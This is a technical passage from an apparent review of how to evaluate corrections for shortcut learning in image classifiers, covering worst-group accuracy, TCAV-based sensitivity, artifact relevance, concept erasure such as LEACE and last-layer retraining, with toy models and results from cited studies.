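High accuracy in every group limits how much the model can rely on the artifact. If adding or removing the artifact changes a prediction, the model must be wrong about at least one of the two versions. So if the groups with and without the artifact are otherwise alike, the flip rate in a class (the share of predictions that change) can't exceed the sum of the model's error rates in those two groups. A worst-group accuracy of 95% means a flip rate of at most 10%, and 85% means at most 30%. CFKD's worst-group accuracy on symmetric Smiling was 51.2%, which gives a limit of 98%, too high to be informative. The corrections in Delzer and Bender's study rarely did well enough for the limit to be useful.

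A low score doesn't prove that the shortcut remains. The group may be harder than the others, as the benign skin lesions without patches seem to be, or some of its labels may be wrong. If 10% of a group's labels are wrong, a perfect model will score 90% on that group, and Delzer and Bender note that CelebA's labels are known to be inconsistent. A reference model trained on data without the correlation gives a better idea of the accuracy achievable in each group.

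Worst-group accuracy can also rise while the response to the artifact stays the same, for example when the model gets better at the real task. In the toy model with w = 3, doubling the distance between the classes along the true signal x raises accuracy in the conflicting groups from 30.9% to 69.1%. Cutting w from 3 to 1 instead would give the same accuracy, but after doubling the distance, the artifact still moves the score by six points.

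Changing the decision threshold can have a similar effect. Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, multiplied each class's score by a constant and then predicted the class with the highest result. They chose the constants on validation images with group labels. Without retraining, this raised an uncorrected CelebA model's worst-group accuracy from 34.5% to 82.8%, compared with 88.4% for Group DRO. Blond is the rarer class, so standard training makes the model less likely to predict it. Raising the score for "blond" helps the model recognize blond men but causes more mistakes on people with dark hair.

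If the scores are probabilities, multiplying them by constants shifts every image's log-odds by the same amount. The scaled score change stays the same, and the network responds to gender as it did before.

Giving rare examples more weight during training can also raise worst-group accuracy without targeting the shortcut. In Seo and Han's comparison, weighting the two hair colours equally, without using gender labels, raised it on CelebA from 34.5% to 70.6%. A concept-level correction therefore has to beat an uncorrected model with the same class weighting and threshold tuning before the tester can attribute the improvement to the concept.

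Kina and Petersen (2026), in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, go further and adjust the scores separately for each artifact group. They trained a network to detect pneumothorax on X-rays where 75% of the patients with the disease had a chest drain and 75% of those without it did not. If both classes are equally common, the disease has a prevalence of 75% among patients with drains and 25% among the others. A well-calibrated model will learn these different starting probabilities and give a patient with a drain a higher score for the same lung. To recalibrate a probability r from a group's prevalence π to a common prevalence π*, the log-odds change as follows:

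logit(r′) = logit(r) + logit(π*) − logit(π)

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). With a common prevalence of 50%, this subtracts 1.10 from the log-odds of patients with drains and adds 1.10 for patients without them. In practice, Kina and Petersen fitted a flexible calibration curve to each group's validation images, weighted so that the disease was equally common in both groups.

In the aligned test set, only the diseased patients had drains, while in the misaligned one, only the healthy patients did. Recalibration raised the misaligned AUC from 0.23 to 0.73 and lowered the aligned AUC from 0.995 to 0.73, without changing the network. Calibration curves that preserve the order of the scores don't change how patients rank within the drain group or within the group without drains, only how the two groups rank relative to each other. To test whether a correction improved disease detection itself,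 testers can therefore compute the AUC separately for patients with drains and patients without them.

The rise from 0.23 to 0.73 is far too large to be sampling error, but the size of the effect is uncertain. The test sets had 100 images in total, so an AUC of 0.73 on 25 diseased and 25 healthy patients has a margin of about 0.14 either way. The drain labels came from a detector with an AUC of 0.84, and Kina and Petersen kept only its most confident predictions, which probably favoured obvious cases. They also tuned their methods for the harmonic mean of the aligned and misaligned AUCs instead of the worse of the two.

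Recalibration can also overshoot. With MedImageInsight, a frozen pretrained medical image model, the aligned AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.73 while the misaligned AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.90. The lower of the two AUCs rose from 0.64 to 0.73, so this would count as a success on a worst-case measure. But the adjusted scores separated sick from healthy patients better when the drain pointed to the wrong answer than when it pointed to the right one.

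Kina and Petersen conclude that the network's representation still contains diagnostic features and that the main fault lies in the classification head. The experiment shows that the scores contained usable information about the disease, but not that the network had stopped using the drain. Pasting a drain into an X-ray would change the network's own score by the same amount as before. The adjustment compensates for this only if someone supplies the correct drain label for every new patient.

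In the toy model with w = 3, the ideal adjustment subtracts 3a from the score, which leaves 2x and an accuracy of 84.1% in every group. If someone records the artifact's status incorrectly, the same adjustment adds 3a, and the score becomes 2x + 6a. Accuracy in the conflicting groups is then 2.3%, compared with 30.9% for the uncorrected model. A hospital considering this approach would have to test it with drain labels as good as those it can supply in daily use.

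## Measuring the model's remaining sensitivity to the artifact's direction

Testers can move a model's activations along the artifact's CAV and measure how much the output changes. In a corrected model, this response is called residual sensitivity. Measuring it requires no edited images or conflicting cases, and it works for artifacts without an outline, such as a brightness shift. However, the measurement can be no more accurate than the CAV, and the usual summary leaves out the size of the response.

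### The TCAV score and its distance from 0.5

Let a(x) be the activations of image x at a chosen layer, f the head's score for one class, and v the CAV, scaled to length 1. The directional sensitivity is

S(x) = ∇f(a(x)) · v

This is the rate at which the class score rises as the activations move slightly along v. Kim and colleagues summarized it with the TCAV score (short for "testing with concept activation vectors"), the share of a class's images for which S(x) is positive. Studies of corrections often compute this share over images that contain the artifact. A score near 0.5 means that moving along v raises the class score about as often as it lowers it. These studies therefore report the distance

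ΔTCAV = |TCAV − 0.5|

and treat 0 as the ideal.

The TCAV score's distance from 0.5 is a poor summary when sensitivities are large but differ in sign. Suppose 50 of 100 images have a sensitivity of +3 and the other 50 have −3, perhaps because a patch pushes small lesions towards "benign" and large ones towards "malignant". The TCAV score is then 0.5 and the distance is 0, even though every output depends strongly on the patch. The mean absolute sensitivity is 3, which shows this dependence.

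The distance can also exaggerate reliance, as the toy model with true signal x and artifact a shows. The artifact's direction is the a axis, so the score 2x + w·a has a sensitivity of w for every image. In the last row, u is random noise that the artifact makes stronger or weaker.

| Score | TCAV score | Distance from 0.5 | Mean absolute sensitivity | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x + 3a | 1 | 0.5 | 3 | 68.5% |
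| 2x + 0.04a | 1 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 1% |
| 2x | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0% |
| 2x + 2u·a | 0.5 | 0 | 1.6 | 36.5% |

The distance is at its maximum for a model that relies heavily on the artifact, for one that barely uses it and for one that ignores it. The model that ignores it has a TCAV score of 0 because its sensitivity is exactly zero, which doesn't count as positive. Only the model with the noise term has the ideal distance, but reversing the artifact changes more than a third of its predictions.

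Both errors occur in real networks. Dreyer and colleagues corrected an EfficientNet-B0 that recognized blond hair in CelebA partly by the absence of a shirt collar. RRR, the method that penalizes sensitivity to masked pixels, moved the TCAV score from 24.8% to 50.4%, almost the ideal value. But the mean absolute sensitivity fell by only 26%, and accuracy was still 75.6% on images with collars, compared with 95.4% on the clean test set. In another experiment, the artifact was a text message hidden in the lowest bits of the pixel values of skin-lesion images. RR-ClArC reduced the mean absolute sensitivity of a ResNet-18 by 99%, although the resulting TCAV score of 75.7% looks like a failure.

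A report should therefore give the size of the response as well as its sign. The raw size depends on the units of the scores and activations, so it needs scaling. Let d be the average distance along v between images with and without the artifact, and G the gap between the classes' mean scores at the same artifact status. Then

S(x) · d / G

estimates how far the artifact moves the score, as a fraction of the gap between the classes. In the toy model, this gives w/2, the same as the scaled score change in an insertion test.

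A gradient describes only the effect of a very small step, so it can miss an effect that has leveled off. Suppose a score rises by one point as the activations move from 0 to 1 along v, then stays flat. If a patch moves them from 0 to 3, the gradient on images with the patch is zero, but removing the patch would still lower the score by a point. Testers can catch this by computing the effect of the whole step, f(a) − f(a − d·v), on images with the artifact. This matters most for RR-ClArC, which trains the gradient to be small at particular points and doesn't directly control the model's response further away.

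### Why the correction's own CAV is a poor judge

P-ClArC's projection makes the sensitivity along its own CAV zero by construction. It replaces a with a − v vᵀ(a − z), so moving a by a small amount ε along v changes the result by

ε(v − v vᵀv) = 0

because vᵀv = 1. This holds for every image and every v, including a random vector that has nothing to do with the artifact. A sensitivity of zero therefore confirms only that the software carries out the projection.

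RR-ClArC has a similar problem. Its penalty, (∇f(a) · v)², is the square of S(x), so low sensitivity afterwards shows that training reduced the quantity it penalized. Measuring S(x) on new images can show whether the reduction extends beyond the training set, but not whether v was the right direction.

The part of the artifact's effect that v misses can be large. If c is the cosine similarity between v and the shift that the artifact causes in the activations, the part of the shift at right angles to v has a relative length of

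√(1 − c²)

The pattern-CAVs of Dreyer and colleagues exceeded a cosine of 0.9, which leaves less than 44% of the shift's length outside the CAV's direction. Their classifier-based CAVs stayed below 0.6, which leaves more than 80%. The head can respond to this remainder without changing S(x).

Choosing a correction method by residual sensitivity along the original CAV can favor the less effective one. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues reported that a vision transformer's sensitivity before correction was 1.47 for the black circle, 0.45 for the timestamp and 0.38 for brightness. RR-ClArC reduced all three to 0.00, but accuracy on images with the artifact hardly improved. RRR, which doesn't train on the CAV, left sensitivities of 0.24 for the circle and 0.14 for the timestamp, yet it recovered much more accuracy.

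When Pahde and colleagues fitted classifier-based CAVs at the transformer's last layer, the vectors separated images with and without each of these artifacts with an AUC of at least 0.97, so the CAVs' detection performance would have given no warning.

### Fitting new CAVs to the corrected model

A fairer test estimates the artifact's direction again, without reusing the correction's vector.

1. Collect new images with and without the artifact, including designs that played no part in the correction. Balance them so that the artifact is equally common in each class.
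2. Run them through the corrected model, with any projection switched on, and record the activations at the corrected layer and several later ones.
3. Fit a pattern-CAV and a classifier-based CAV at each layer.
4. Compute the TCAV score, the mean and mean absolute sensitivity, and the effect of a full step.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for the uncorrected model, the sham-corrected model and any reference model.
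6. Repeat them for the corrected model with vectors fitted to shuffled artifact labels.

RR-ClArC freezes the layers up to and including the one where the original CAV was fitted, so refitting a CAV there with the same images and estimator would produce the same vector. The later layers have changed, and the artifact may now have a different direction in them.

For a projection, new images are essential. After the projection, the difference between the mean activations with and without the artifact is

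δ − v vᵀδ

where δ is the difference before it. If v is a pattern-CAV, it points along δ for the images it was fitted to, so the result for those images is zero by arithmetic. For new images, the result is whatever v failed to capture. With the green and blue patches from the insertion example, a CAV fitted to green patches leaves a shift of (0, 0.8) for blue ones. A pattern-CAV refitted to blue patches would point straight along that remaining shift, and its sensitivity would show whether the head responds to it.

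Using a second estimator guards against the faults of the first, but pattern-CAVs deserve more trust than classifier-based CAVs. A classifier-based CAV can show sensitivity to the artifact even when the model ignores it, and its direction depends on the scale of each neuron's activations. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues found that rescaling the activations before fitting brought classifier-based CAVs closer to the true direction, though pattern-CAVs remained closer. If only the classifier-based CAV shows a response, testers should run an insertion test before concluding that the correction failed.

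The choice of layer matters because some layers represent an artifact too poorly for the test to be informative. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, a CAV for pacemakers separated X-rays with and without pacemakers with an AUC of 0.70 at the fourth convolutional layer of VGG16 and 0.98 at the tenth. Low sensitivity at the fourth layer would therefore be weak evidence that the model ignores pacemakers.

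CAVs fitted to shuffled labels show how much the output responds to directions that don't represent the artifact. If the sensitivity along the refitted CAV is well above the sensitivities along 99 of these CAVs, the model still responds to something associated with the artifact. If it falls within their range and is close to the reference model's sensitivity, this supports the claim that the correction worked, provided the uncorrected model's sensitivity was clearly above the shuffled-label range in the same test.

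The repeated refitting that Kim and colleagues used to discard meaningless concepts doesn't measure how sensitive a corrected model remains to the artifact's direction. It tests whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5, which checks only whether the sign of the response is consistent. A corrected model's score may not differ significantly from 0.5 because large responses of opposite sign cancel out or because the refitted vectors are noisy. With hundreds of refits, even a negligible response can be statistically significant if its sign is consistent.

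### Sensitivity in the 2025 Reveal to Revise evaluation

For ResNet50, Pahde and colleagues reported accuracy, the TCAV distance, and artifact relevance, which is the share of a heatmap that falls on the artifact.

| Correction | TCAV distance: circle | TCAV distance: timestamp | TCAV distance: brightness | Artifact relevance: circle | Artifact relevance: timestamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Further training only (sham) | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
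| RRR | 0.19 | 0.30 | – | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| RR-ClArC | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| P-ClArC | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.19 |

RR-ClArC has the smallest TCAV distance on all three datasets, as expected of a method that trains on the sensitivity itself. For the circle, the distance is 0.00, but inserting the circle still lowered accuracy by ten points, so the model still relied on the circle in a way the distance did not detect.

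P-ClArC shows the opposite disagreement. On brightness, its distance was 0.30, barely below the sham's 0.33, yet its accuracy on brightened images was only three points below RR-ClArC's. A projection should also make the sensitivity zero. The distance was probably 0.30 because the evaluation took the gradient of the head alone, without the projection in front of it. The head's weights are unchanged, so it would still respond if its inputs moved along v, but in use the projection holds every image at the same position along v. Including the projection would make the sensitivity zero by construction, and leaving it out measures the response to inputs that the head never receives, so neither version can be used to judge whether P-ClArC worked.

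The distance also failed to track the model's behaviour in the electrocardiogram experiment. It was only 0.06 before any correction, when the inserted signal was causing many false alarms. RR-ClArC and P-ClArC prevented most of these false alarms, but the distance rose to 0.09 and 0.10 respectively. A tester relying on the distance would have seen little wrong at the start and then concluded that both corrections had made the model slightly worse.

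### Relevance inside an artifact mask

Artifact relevance comes from heatmaps that divide responsibility for an output among the pixels. Pahde and colleagues used layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backwards through the network, layer by layer, and assigns each pixel i a relevance Rᵢ. If Mᵢ is 1 for pixels inside the artifact's mask and 0 elsewhere, the artifact relevance is

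Σ|RᵢMᵢ| / Σ|Rᵢ|

For ResNet50, the share of relevance inside the artifact mask stayed well above zero after every correction. The lowest value was 0.18, for P-ClArC on the timestamp, while RR-ClArC had 0.42 on the circle and 0.34 on the timestamp. These numbers don't mean that the artifact causes 42% or 34% of the decision. A mask that covers 30% of an image will receive 30% of the relevance if the heatmap is spread evenly, and the masked pixels may include useful parts of the picture. A better target than zero is therefore the relevance of the same region in a reference model that never learned the shortcut.

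In the electrocardiograms, the mask covered the first second of a ten-second recording, so evenly spread relevance would put a share of 0.10 inside the mask. The actual share fell from 0.48 to 0.26 with RR-ClArC and to 0.28 with P-ClArC, which fits the drop in false alarms better than the TCAV distance does. With RRR, however, the share rose to 0.57 although false alarms fell from 43% to 32%.

One reason for such disagreements is that artifact relevance is a share of a total. If the artifact and the lesion each contribute 3 units of relevance, the artifact's share is 0.5. If further training raises the lesion's contribution to 9, the share falls to 0.25, although the artifact contributes as much as before. The formula also uses absolute values, so relevance counts equally whether the pixels push towards the artifact's favoured class or away from it.

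Artifact relevance favors RRR, just as sensitivity favors RR-ClArC, because RRR trains the model to respond less to pixels inside the mask and artifact relevance measures attention to those pixels. On VGG16, RRR lowered the relevance of the circle from 0.45 to 0.05, the lowest of any method, but accuracy on images with the circle remained nine points below clean accuracy.

Artifact relevance cannot show whether a model uses brightness. The brightness shift affects the whole image, so the mask would have to cover every pixel. Every Mᵢ would then be 1, and so would the artifact relevance of every model, whether or not it used brightness. This is why the table has no relevance figures for brightness. Corrections that need a mask have the same problem. When Dreyer and colleagues applied RRR with full-image masks to a VGG16 that estimated bone age, accuracy on brightened X-rays stayed at 49.8%.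 RR-ClArC raised it to 77.7% and lowered the mean absolute sensitivity by 92%.

### Does the CAV measure the artifact?

Even a newly fitted CAV may represent something that accompanies the artifact. Suppose p is the direction for chest drains and q, at right angles to it, is the direction for collapsed lungs. Because drains and collapsed lungs occur together, a CAV fitted to X-rays with and without drains might be v = 0.8p + 0.6q. A model that ignores drains and correctly responds to collapsed lungs will have a sensitivity along v of 0.6 times its response to q. The tester would wrongly conclude that the model still relies on drains.

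The CAV's accuracy at detecting the artifact doesn't rule this out. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on the activations of a ResNet50. For each object, they collected 50 images that the probe had wrongly classified as containing it, and trained a second probe to recognize those images. The second probe was trained without any images of the object, but still detected it with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the standard probes and 50% for guessing. The two probes' vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.62.

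Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues conclude that the standard probes depend heavily on features that accompany the object. The cosine similarity probably overstates this, because they chose the second probe's examples based on the first probe's mistakes, so the second vector depends on the first. The accuracy result still shows that a probe can do almost as well as a standard one without learning from the object.

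Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, tested how much equally accurate probes can differ in what they measure. The argument starts with two scores for a target T and a correlated attribute N, both either 0 or 1:

s₁ = T and s₂ = T + αN, with α between 0 and 1

Every example with T = 1 scores at least 1 on s₂, and every example with T = 0 scores at most α. Both scores therefore separate the classes perfectly, with an AUC of 1, but only s₂ changes when N changes and T stays the same.

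The main experiment used CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews that people had rewritten to change one opinion at a time. Klein trained 70 kinds of probe to predict the reviewer's opinion of the service from the activations of a language model, Qwen2.5-7B. In the training data, the opinions of the food and the service agreed 90% of the time. The test changed only the opinion of the food and measured how much the probe's service score changed, as a fraction of the score gap between reviews with good and bad service. Two other language models checked the rewritten reviews, and Klein kept the 86 of 210 that both accepted.

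Nine probes had AUCs statistically equivalent to that of the most accurate probe, within a margin of 0.01. Changing the opinion of the food moved their service scores by .54 to .83 of the class gap. With a second language model, Gemma-2-9B, the range was .25 to .63. Replacing neutral words with synonyms, as a placebo, had little effect. Accuracy also did not predict which probes were less sensitive to the unwanted attribute, since its rank correlation with that sensitivity ranged from −.61 to +.38 across tasks.

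Changing only the opinion of the service would not have exposed the problem, because every probe close to the best in accuracy responded to that change by .84 to 1.19 of the class gap, as a good measure of service should. Their responses to food ranged from −.10 to .89. A CAV that reacts strongly to an inserted drain may therefore also react to collapsed lungs.

Balancing the training data helped the most. When food and service opinions were unrelated in training, changing the food opinion moved the service scores of the near-best Qwen2.5-7B probes by .02 to .28 on average. Scores for individual reviews still moved up or down, typically by .25. With the correlated training data, choosing the probe by its accuracy on conflicting reviews instead of all reviews reduced the average shift from .69 to .54. Adding candidate probes that first projected out the food opinion's direction reduced it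 further to .34, with almost no loss of accuracy.

The exact figures don't carry over to medical images. Klein studied text and linear probes, examined one or two unwanted attributes per task, and relied on model judges that often disagreed. On another task, detecting negative product reviews, the most accurate probes barely responded to the unwanted attribute, negation. But testers can run the same check on any CAV, including one for images. For a drain CAV, they compute each image's position along v, then measure how far it moves when an editor adds a drain and how far it moves when the editor adds or removes a collapsed lung without changing whether a drain is present. If the lung edit moves the image half as far as the drain edit, the CAV is measuring both, and its sensitivity can't be attributed to the drain.

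Inspecting the neurons with the largest weights in a CAV can show what has contaminated it. In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues retrieved the image regions for which these neurons mattered most. For a timestamp inserted into skin-lesion images, the pattern-CAV's main neurons corresponded to the timestamp, while the classifier-based CAV also gave large weights to neurons for unrelated features. A tester who finds lung tissue among the regions for a chest-drain CAV should refit the CAV on better-balanced images before using it to judge a correction.

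## Telling information that remains from information the model uses

If a probe still detects the artifact after a correction, claim (c), that the activations no longer contain it, is false. This result doesn't show whether the artifact still changes the output. A probe can also fail to detect the artifact at a layer from which the model still recovers it. Testers therefore have to measure separately whether a probe can decode the artifact and whether the model relies on it.

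### Four combinations

The toy model with true signal x and artifact a can illustrate all four combinations. Each cell gives the activations at one layer and the score the head computes from them.

| | Output depends on the artifact | Output does not depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe detects the artifact | Activations x and a; score 2x + 3a | Activations x and a; score 2x |
| Linear probe fails | Activations x, h₁ and h₂ = h₁·a; score 2x + 3h₁h₂ | Activation x; score 2x |

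The two models in the top row have identical activations, so every probe gives the same results for both. But reversing the artifact changes 68.5% of the first model's predictions and none of the second's.

In the bottom-left model, h₁ is +1 or −1 at random. When a is +1, the pair (h₁, h₂) is (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and when a is −1, it is (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both cases average to (0, 0), and any weighted sum of h₁ and h₂ has an AUC of exactly 0.5 for detecting the artifact. A linear probe trained by logistic regression gives both numbers zero weight and stays at chance. A later layer can still recover the artifact by multiplying h₁ and h₂, because h₁·h₂ = a. Ordinary networks can do this without a multiplication step, because the product also equals |h₁ + h₂| − 1, and two ReLU neurons, which replace negative numbers with zero, can compute the absolute value.

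The bottom-right model no longer encodes the artifact, but a probe on the biased training data would suggest that it does. In that data, the artifact agrees with the label in 95% of cases, and the sign of x matches the artifact 81% of the time. A probe could reach that accuracy by detecting the label, so probes need the same class-balanced data as refitted CAVs.

Real networks show the same separation. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, trained DINOv2, a pretrained vision transformer, on their own version of Waterbirds. The background matched the bird in all 2,066 training images, so the model could fit the labels equally well using either one. Standard training reached a worst-group accuracy of 51.6%. Penalizing the output's dependence on the direction that represents the background raised worst-group accuracy to between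 93% and 97.7%. Every test bird appeared on both backgrounds, so 93% worst-group accuracy means swapping the background changed at most 14% of the predictions in a class.

The penalties achieved this in different ways. One penalized the squared gradient along the background's direction, as RR-ClArC does, and the original probe still detected the background almost perfectly afterwards. Another multiplied the gradient by the image's position along that direction before squaring. Under that penalty, images of the same class on land and water moved closer together in activation space, and even a newly trained nonlinear probe failed to detect the background. A tester would have missed this difference by checking only worst-group accuracy, and would have wrongly rejected the first correction by relying only on the probe.

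### What linear erasure guarantees

Linear erasure edits the activations so that no linear probe can detect a chosen property. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this succeeds exactly when inputs with the artifact and inputs without it have the same mean activation. A linear probe trained with any convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression, then does no better than a constant guess.

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) equalizes the means while moving the activations as little as possible. It first rescales the activation space so that every direction has the same variance, then projects out whatever correlates with the artifact and undoes the rescaling. P-ClArC with a pattern-CAV also equalizes the means of the images used to fit it, but it usually moves the activations further.

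Equal means don't stop a nonlinear layer from recovering the artifact, as the pair h₁ and h₂ shows. Fel and colleagues observed this in DINOv2 when they applied LEACE at the ninth layer and trained the rest of the network around it. At that layer, the AUC for detecting the background was 0.44 with the original probe, 0.59 with a refitted linear probe, and above 0.98 with a nonlinear probe. The land and water activations had matching means but were spread out in different directions. Within two more layers, linear probes could detect the background again.

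To show that the artifact is gone, a tester should therefore start with the original probe, then refit a linear probe, then train a nonlinear probe at the same layer, and finally repeat the test at later layers. Fel and colleagues use a similar series of probes, which helps to distinguish an artifact that has moved to a new direction from one that is now encoded nonlinearly. Even if every probe fails, a stronger probe might still find the artifact. *LEACE* points out that, in the worst case, a network could encode information cryptographically, so that no practical probe could extract it.

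The guarantee also depends on the data used for fitting. Suppose a tester applies LEACE to the activations x and a in the toy model's biased training data. There, the true signal and the artifact have a covariance of 0.9. After erasure, the only quantity a linear head can use is

x − 0.9a

This value has zero covariance with the artifact, as the guarantee requires, but it still depends on the artifact. A head that predicts the value's sign is right in 54% of aligned cases and 97% of conflicting ones, and reversing the artifact changes 43% of its predictions. The erasure has overcorrected the model, which still passes a linear probe test on the biased data.

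Fitting LEACE on data where the artifact is equally common in both classes avoids the problem, because the covariance between x and a is then zero and LEACE removes only a. A probe trained within a single class would also have exposed the faulty version, since x − 0.9a differs by 1.8 on average between cases with a = +1 and a = −1.

### Erasing a property and watching the output

Erasing a property can also test whether the model uses it, as in amnesic probing. If the model was using the property, its performance should fall more than it does after removing the same number of random directions.

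*Amnesic Probing* applied this to BERT, a language model that predicts words. The table shows four of the grammatical properties it tested. The figures in brackets are the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After erasing the property | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% (59.3%) | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
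| Type of name (person, place, etc.) | 93.5% (86.1%) | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech | 92.3% (31.8%) | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% (11.4%) | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe detected the start of a phrase well above the guessing rate, but erasing that information did not lower word accuracy, so the model apparently did not use it. Part of speech was almost as easy to decode as the type of name, but erasing part of speech did far more harm than erasing the type of name. Across all six properties in the experiment, the correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure was close to zero.

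The last row shows why the random control matters. Erasing grammatical relations nearly destroyed the model's performance, but so did removing 738 random directions, so only about five points of the drop are specific to grammatical relations. A second control is to give the erased property back to the model as an explicit input and retrain the output layer. If performance doesn't recover, the erasure removed something else as well. For grammatical relations, word accuracy recovered to only 73.8%.

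Results like these depend on how precisely the method erases the property. *Amnesic Probing* trained a series of linear classifiers and projected out each one's direction in turn, a procedure called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). When *LEACE* repeated the part-of-speech experiment, INLP removed 360 dimensions without fully erasing the property, whereas LEACE needed to remove only 17. INLP had its largest effect at the sixth layer and LEACE at the eleventh, so a tester using INLP would have looked for the model's use of part of speech in the wrong layer.

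To measure how reliable such interventions are, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, trained separate probes to check the edited activations. Completeness, C, measures how thoroughly an intervention changes the target property. Selectivity, S, measures how little it changes another property. Both run from 0 to 1, and reliability is their harmonic mean:

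R = 2CS / (C + S)

Their task was to choose a verb form in sentences such as "the boy with the keys locks the door". The target property was whether the subject ("boy") is singular or plural, and the other property was the number of the noun closest to the verb ("keys"). In BERT's final layer, INLP had a completeness of 0.33 and a selectivity of 0.78, for a reliability of 0.46. Another removal method had a reliability of 0.43. AlterRep, which changes singular to plural instead of erasing the distinction, scored 1.00 for completeness, 0.72 for selectivity and 0.83 for reliability. No method was reliable at every layer. A 2026 paper, *Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs*, uses the same three measures on larger language models and reports perfect completeness for its own method.

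When a removal has a completeness of only 0.33, an unchanged output is weak evidence that the model ignores the property. However, the measurement itself may explain part of the low score. Canby and colleagues note that every subject in a real sentence has a grammatical number, so the probes used to check the removal had not been trained on activations like the erased ones.

Image artifacts don't have this problem, because some images have no drain or patch. Testers can therefore take a full step along the CAV, as in a sensitivity test, to switch the artifact's representation from "present" to "absent" instead of erasing it. Even if the output doesn't change, the model may still use the artifact nonlinearly. In the h₁ and h₂ example, the head relies on the artifact, but the means are already equal, so there is no step to take.

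### Last-layer retraining

Deep Feature Reweighting (DFR), which refits only the last layer on balanced groups, clearly shows the difference between decodability and reliance. In the toy model, DFR gives the artifact a weight of zero, but a probe would still detect the artifact perfectly.

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), who introduced the method in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, first checked whether networks with a shortcut had also learned the real task. They trained a ResNet50 on Waterbirds images in which the background matched the bird 95% of the time. Replacing the backgrounds of the test images with plain grey raised its worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 93.7%. For a network trained on images in which the background always matched, the same change raised it from 38.4% to 94%. Both networks had learned to recognize the birds,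 but their last layers gave the background too much weight.

Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, found that networks can discard features the task needs before they reach the last layer. They refitted the classifier on features selected from all layers, not just the last, and reported significantly higher worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks.

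Refitting on a small balanced set also leaves some reliance on the artifact by chance. In the toy model, a last layer refitted on 200 balanced examples would typically give the artifact a weight about 0.2 away from the correct value of zero, which corresponds to a flip rate of about 5%. With 2,000 examples, the typical flip rate would be below 2%.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested DFR on the ISIC skin lesions with coloured patches. They created the missing group by pasting patches beside malignant lesions in both the balanced retraining set and the test set. The table gives the mean accuracy over five training runs.

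| Group | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Benign without patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign with patch | 100% | 95.8% |
| Malignant without patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant with pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

The paper's headline result is a rise in accuracy from 64.4% to 85.8% for the group that was worst before the correction. The lowest group accuracy rose only to 77.7%, because benign lesions without patches were the worst group after the correction.

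The table also shows that the corrected model still responds to patches. Before retraining, the model recognized malignant lesions about equally often with and without a pasted patch. Afterwards, it recognized 98.6% of those with a patch and 85.8% of those without. The last layer may have learned to distinguish pasted patches from real ones. In the retraining data, every pasted patch was next to a malignant lesion and every real patch was next to a benign one, so signs of pasting predicted the label. This would also explain why accuracy is high in both patch groups. Pasting neutral ovals beside benign and malignant lesions would test this.

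Le and colleagues found further signs of the shortcut inside the network. Retraining set 96% of the last layer's weights to zero, including those of neurons that responded only to patches. Some of the remaining neurons responded to the lesion when no patch was present but to the patch when there was one. This evidence comes from a few heatmaps, which Le and colleagues acknowledge may be inaccurate, so it doesn't show how much these neurons affected the diagnoses.

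Mixed neurons are a problem because the last layer can change a neuron's weight but can't separate what the neuron encodes. Suppose one neuron computes x + a, where a is the artifact, and another computes only a. Subtracting the second from the first cancels the artifact. If retraining gives the second neuron a weight of zero, the artifact is no longer cancelled, and a prediction based on x + a alone changes in 48% of cases when the artifact is reversed. The best test for this is to add the artifact to images and measure how often predictions flip, since a probe would detect the artifact whether or not it is cancelled.

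### Does less information mean less reliance?

A correction that removes information about the artifact should also reduce the model's reliance on it, as long as the useful features survive. *Correct-N-Contrast* (Zhang, Sohoni and colleagues, 2022) offers evidence for this. The method starts with an ordinary classifier that has learned the shortcut, so its predictions can stand in for missing artifact labels. It then trains a second network to give similar activations to images of the same class that the first classifier labelled differently, and different activations to images of different classes that the first classifier labelled the same.

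The comparison is between the full method (CNC) and three simpler ways of choosing which images to pull together or push apart. Artifact information is the estimated mutual information between the activations and the artifact, on the paper's scale. It is zero if the activations contain no information about the artifact.

| Version | Waterbirds: worst-group accuracy | Waterbirds: artifact information | CelebA: worst-group accuracy | CelebA: artifact information |
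|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs chosen by class only | 62.3% | 4.84 | 61.5% | 3.22 |
| Pushes apart different classes | 82.2% | 1.60 | 79.2% | 2.38 |
| Pushes apart same predictions | 86.1% | 0.16 | 75.0% | 2.13 |
| CNC | 88.5% | 0.02 | 88.8% | 1.45 |

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rises steadily as artifact information falls. On CelebA, the third version has less artifact information than the second but lower worst-group accuracy, and the best version still retains almost half as much artifact information as the worst.

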